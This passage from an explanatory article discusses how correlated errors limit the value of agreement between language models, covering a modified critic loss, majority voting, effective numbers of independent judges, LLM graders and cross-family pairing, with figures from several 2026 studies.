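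Marchant and colleagues prove that, because of this problem, training may not maximize disagreement even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. They replace the loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the model's chosen class. In the example, the new loss is 0.31 for the critic that disagrees and 0.44 for the one that agrees, so the critic that disagrees correctly gets the lower loss. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the larger Δ almost 80% of the time. A larger Δ usually raises the bound, but the bound is falsely reassuring if the critic finds too little disagreement. Even with the new loss, the bound failed more often than it should have when δ was small.

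### Agreement between language models

People who use finished language models usually can't retrain them. They often compare answers from several models instead, or several answers from one model, and trust the answers that match. How much a match is worth depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly:

| Correlation between errors | Matching answers that are right | Disagreement rate |
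|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 6% |

The error rate is 20% in every row. At a correlation of 0.4, disagreement happens to be a good estimate of the error rate. At 0.8, disagreement is far too low, and an answer the models agree on is barely more likely to be right than a single model's answer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, k models with correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, or about 2.2 for these nine judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

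Language models' forecasts are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Pairwise correlations can still understate how often every model in a group is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, but a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

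Voting doesn't help much if the models choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Repeated answers from one model have a similar weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate overall, and its highly consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time. Higher agreement therefore didn't mean higher accuracy.

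Shared errors also distort grading when one model's answers replace the missing labels. Kim and colleagues compared language models on multiple-choice leaderboards and found that a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. This was especially common when both models came from the same company. The judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

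Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the errors they shared. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activations of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for about half of these shared errors. The rest depended on how often each model was wrong, so a more accurate second model can be a better check than one from a different family.
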